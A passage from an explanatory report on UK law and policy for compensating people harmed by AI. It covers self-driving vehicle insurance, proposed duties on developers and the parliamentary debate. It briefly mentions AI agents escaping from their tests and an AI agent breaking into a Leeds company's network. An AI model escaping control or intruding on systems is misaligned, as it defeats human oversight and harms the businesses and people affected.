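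Hindsight is a reason not to let public opinion decide whether a particular developer was careless, but it is a weaker reason to ignore public opinion when choosing the general rule. Strict liability would reduce the problem, because the court would not have to decide what the developer should have foreseen. Parliament could also ask people better questions before choosing a rule. For example, it could tell them that the developer had tested its system thoroughly, that the hospital had skipped its checks and that higher damages might raise prices. If most people still wanted the developer to pay first and recover part of the cost from the hospital, their view would deserve considerable weight.

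## What has Parliament enacted, and what is it being asked to enact?

Self-driving vehicles are the only kind of AI system for which Parliament has decided who must compensate the victim. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays first. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 determines which company is responsible to the government for how the vehicle drives. The main rules of both Acts apply in England, Wales and Scotland, but not Northern Ireland.

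### The insurer pays first

Someone hit by an ordinary car usually has to show that its driver was careless, which is no help if nobody was driving. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist in York, whose injuries would justify £300,000 in compensation. The 2018 Act deals with the claim in three steps:

1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer. The cyclist must prove that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective.
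2. The insurer pays, less a deduction if the cyclist was partly at fault. If a court put the cyclist's share at 20%, the insurer would pay £240,000.
3. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the car's manufacturer.

The developer's liability matters only at the third step, where the Act leaves the ordinary law unchanged. The insurer has to prove negligence, or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act, as the cyclist would have had to. If the manufacturer took reasonable care and the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect, the insurer bears the £240,000 and passes it on through premiums. The Act therefore moves the task of proving liability from an injured cyclist to an insurer, which is better equipped for it, but does not make developers strictly liable.

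The person in the driver's seat can also claim if they are hurt, unless the accident was caused entirely by their carelessness in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate to do so. An insurer may refuse to pay an owner who altered the software against the policy's terms, or who failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay the cyclist in those cases, but it can try to recover the money from the owner.

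The Act does not say what it means for a car to "cause" an accident. Suppose the car brakes sharply for a child and a cyclist runs into the back of it. If braking counts as causing the accident, the insurer must pay something even though the car did what a good driver would have done. If the car must also have driven badly, the cyclist has to argue about fault, which the Act was meant to avoid.

### Who answers for the driving

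Under the 2024 Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test for authorisation.

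Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who could take control but is not driving. The police cannot prosecute that person for speeding or running a red light while the car drives itself. This immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed. It covers only offences that arise from the driving, so the user must still make sure the car is insured. Where there is no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

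| Who is in the vehicle | Who pays an injured cyclist first | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| A user-in-charge, while the car drives itself | The insurer, without proof of fault | The authorised self-driving entity |
| A driver who has taken back control | The driver's insurer, if the driver was careless | The driver |
| Passengers only, or nobody | The insurer, without proof of fault | The authorised self-driving entity, with the operator responsible for oversight |

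Ministers can fine these companies or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. If a company breaks its obligations, they can also issue a "redress notice" requiring it to put right the loss or inconvenience this caused. A company can commit a crime if it hides safety information from the government or gives it false information. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame.

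The 2018 Act's liability rules came into force in April 2021. They apply only to vehicles the government has officially recognised as self-driving, so a test car with a safety driver still comes under the ordinary law. Ministers are introducing the 2024 Act in stages. In June 2025 they brought the first commercial pilots of driverless taxis and small buses forward to spring 2026, and aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, announced in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in London in 2026. Uber and the British developer Wayve had already announced plans for a London pilot. The 2024 Act created a permit for such services, and a service that resembles a taxi also needs the local licensing authority's consent.

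### Could the same model work for other AI?

Parliament was able to build on the existing system of motor insurance. British drivers have had to insure against injuring other people since 1930, and a number plate is usually enough to identify the insurer. Motor insurers also pay for a fund that compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. No equivalent exists for the holiday company in Leeds whose network an AI agent broke into. The company might not know which developer's agent was responsible, and that developer might not be insured for the loss.

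Driving is also a single task. The government can judge a car against the obvious standard of a careful human driver, and insurers can estimate the cost of accidents from decades of claims. A general-purpose model may both write poems and read medical scans, so no single test could show that it was safe enough for everything its customers do with it. The 2018 Act covers injury and damage to property, while many of the losses that chatbots and agents cause are purely financial.

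The scan tool looks like a better candidate, because it has one purpose and hospitals know which tools they use. Parliament could require an insurer to pay the patient first and recover the money from the developer later. But causation would be harder to prove for the patient than for the cyclist hit by the car, because the cancer would have existed without the tool. Since even a good tool misses some tumours, the insurer would have to either pay every patient whose tumour was missed or argue with each of them about causation. Paying everyone might be a reasonable way to avoid those disputes, but the insurance would then cover tumours that a good tool would also have missed, as well as those missed because of bad software.

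The model would work best for robots and other machines that injure people directly. In the Law Commission's cleaning-robot example, the family would not have to find out why the robot hit their child, and the makers, who had been exhaustively careful, would pay only if the robot was defective. Somebody would still have to buy the insurance. If a household forgot to renew it, the injured person would have no insurer to claim from, a gap that the motor insurers' fund fills for cars.

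### A duty on developers to prevent harm

For other kinds of AI, the fullest recent plan comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs who examine the government's work on business and technology. In its November report, the committee says the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests these models, relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it may not see new models before release or hear about incidents.

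The committee identifies ten gaps, the ninth of which is inadequate liability and redress. It says that closing the gaps may require five approaches together. Two are particularly relevant to victims: a statutory duty requiring developers to prevent harm, and a framework of digital rights that provides "protections and remedies". The others are targeted rules for known risks, new crimes for misusing models, and an international convention.

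Victims cannot always sue for breach of a statutory duty. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers owe their workers general duties that only the authorities can enforce, so an injured worker has to sue in negligence instead. The Defective Premises Act 1972, by contrast, lets homeowners sue builders whose work makes a home unfit to live in. If an AI Act did not specify whether victims could sue, they would face the same doubt as they do under the Online Safety Act.

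Even a right to sue might not cover every kind of harm. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that regulations required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on the ship. Similarly, if Parliament imposed a duty on developers to prevent biological attacks, the Leeds company might not be able to use it to claim for lost bookings.

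The wording of the duty would also matter, because a duty to prevent harm, taken literally, would make developers liable for every accident. The 1974 Act instead requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that under this wording employers may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a test would cost a developer £1m and prevent £0.8m of harm. Skipping it would not be careless on a simple comparison of the two sums, but under this standard the developer would probably have to run it. In a prosecution, the employer must also prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An AI Act could place the same burden of proof on developers in civil claims, which would help claimants because the developer has most of the evidence.

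An Act that said developers owed a duty of care to anyone they could foreseeably injure would most help the patient with the missed tumour in a claim against the foundation model developer, which probably owes no such duty at present. The patient would still have to prove that a breach of the duty caused the harm.

Most of the committee's other proposals would give powers to public authorities rather than to victims, but several would produce evidence a victim could use. Through compulsory incident reporting, the Leeds company could learn of a break-in it had not noticed and find out when the developer knew about it. Independent checks on safety claims would leave records of what the developer knew before release, and better-protected whistleblowers might reveal internal warnings. A power to halt deployment could prevent further accidents but would not compensate anyone already harmed.

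The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside UK jurisdiction. A duty on those companies would help victims more if the Act also required them to keep a representative and adequate insurance in the UK. Otherwise, a claimant could win in London and still have to seek payment in California.

### A wider AI Bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes both MPs and peers, wants responsibility for preventing harm from AI to sit with "those who are best able to do so". Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says existing laws apply mainly when someone uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers.

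One of its members, Baroness Kennedy, raised the same issue at a hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). Experts had told her that AI has too many layers of developers and buyers for anyone to allocate responsibility. She replied that a car company's owners may know nothing about engines, and suggested looking for whoever profits. Kevin Fong, a hospital consultant, said that machines had suggested diagnoses from heart tracings since he qualified in 1998, and that the doctor remained responsible for interpreting them. But doctors learn how those machines work, and Fong was unsure how to divide responsibility when nobody can explain how an AI system reached its answer.

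The committee's proposed Bill would require companies throughout the supply chain to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. These duties would depend on each company's role and the seriousness of the risk, so the scan tool's developer, the maker of the underlying model and the hospital would each have different things to check. According to Rijo, the committee suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for these duties. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The Bill would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, for example because they could escape human control.

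A single regulator would enforce these rules, write codes of practice, take complaints and punish companies that broke the law. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said redress must be available when something goes wrong. To provide compensation, the Bill would need either an express right to sue or a power for the regulator to order compensation, like the redress notices for self-driving vehicles.

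The Human Rights Act 1998 does not fill this gap, because it lets people sue public authorities that breach their rights but not ordinary private companies. If a government department used a discriminatory AI system to decide benefit claims, a claimant might be able to sue the department but could not use the Act against the developer. The committee's focus on rights could also leave out some victims. A duty to prevent human rights harms might not cover the Leeds company's lost bookings, which are a commercial loss.

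### What the government has said

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Nearly two years later, peers complained that the latest King's Speech did not mention an AI Bill (Hansard, 2026). Even the original plan was narrow. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the plan's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

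Ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it. According to Westminster Brief, the government told the Commons in May 2026 that regulations already apply at the point of use, and pointed to its new powers over chatbots and the work of the AI Security Institute. This approach makes some sense, because a medicines regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI regulator would. But Birtwistle said few rules govern how companies develop, sell or buy AI, except in safety-critical fields such as medicine. By his account, patients harmed by an AI scan tool are among the better protected of those harmed by AI.

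Pressure on the government grew after AI agents escaped from their tests. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the minister, Narayan (2026), told Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That leaves new liability rules possible without promising any.

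The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, calling on countries to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A transcript published by Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026) sets out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham wants to pursue them through the UK's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

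None of the four principles deals with compensation. The second would help victims indirectly, because developers would be expected to report incidents rapidly. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI Bill. This order makes sense for preventing a catastrophe that could start in any country. It is less convincing for liability, because Parliament can decide who pays a patient in Manchester without other countries' agreement, just as it made insurers pay for accidents caused by self-driving cars without waiting for a treaty.

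The government was due to reply to the human rights committee by 14 November. The Open Rights Group complained in its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, that the government had not replied. The government normally has two months to answer a Commons committee, so its reply to the business committee's report is due in January 2027.

### Who wants legislation, and what kind?

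The letter's signatories include Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and the legal reform charity JUSTICE. They want an AI Bill with obligations at every stage of a system's life, an independent regulator, and bans on uses incompatible with human rights. They also want the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it has signed. The convention requires countries to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations. But ratification alone would not let anyone sue, because UK courts enforce a treaty's terms only once Parliament has made them part of domestic law.

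Peers disagreed about whether a Bill was needed and what it should contain. In the June debate, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes called for a law covering every sector and said jobseekers rejected by AI have little or no redress. The Bill he had introduced in 2025 would have created an AI authority and required businesses to appoint AI officers, but it contained no right to compensation. It fell when that session of Parliament ended. Lord Harper preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. Baroness Harding wanted a commission first, like the one that considered human embryology in the 1980s.

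Lord Young of Acton opposed a new regulator. According to Hansard, he argued that more red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments, and that developers already have a commercial reason to make their systems safe. As an example, he said Anthropic had submitted its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute for testing. The argument about red tape is a stronger objection to licences and audits than to a right to sue. The argument about commercial incentives offers little to outsiders such as the Leeds company, which was never the developer's customer.

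Not all of the largest developers seem to oppose intervention. Burnham told MPs that he had spoken to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. But a company can support guardrails without accepting liability. In the same exchange, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A claimant would need this kind of evidence, and a voluntary system lets the company decide how much of it to disclose.

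MPs are also considering cybersecurity law. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to test the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against the evidence it hears. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would extend security and incident-reporting duties to large data centres and companies that manage other businesses' IT, with fines for those that break them. It was not designed to compensate the victims of an attack.

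| Proposal | Who supports it | Could a victim sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty on developers to prevent harm | Business committee | Only if the Act provides for it |
| Digital rights framework with remedies | Business committee | Probably, depending on the remedies |
| Due diligence throughout the supply chain | Human rights committee | Not without an added right to sue |
| Approval of high-risk systems, and bans | Human rights committee, with campaigners also seeking bans | No, a regulator would act |
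| Compulsory incident reporting | Business committee | No, but it would provide evidence |
| AI Security Institute as an independent statutory body | Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer | No |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government | No, regulators would act |
| Product liability for software | Law Commission | Yes |

Parliament could combine enforcement by regulators with claims by victims, as it has in competition law. Once the Competition and Markets Authority has made a final decision that a company broke the rules, that decision binds the courts, so victims only have to prove causation and their losses. An AI Act could do the same. If a regulator had found that a developer released a scan tool without proper testing, the patient would not need to pay experts to prove it again. But regulators investigate only a few cases, so patients would also need the right to bring a claim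 when the regulator had not acted.
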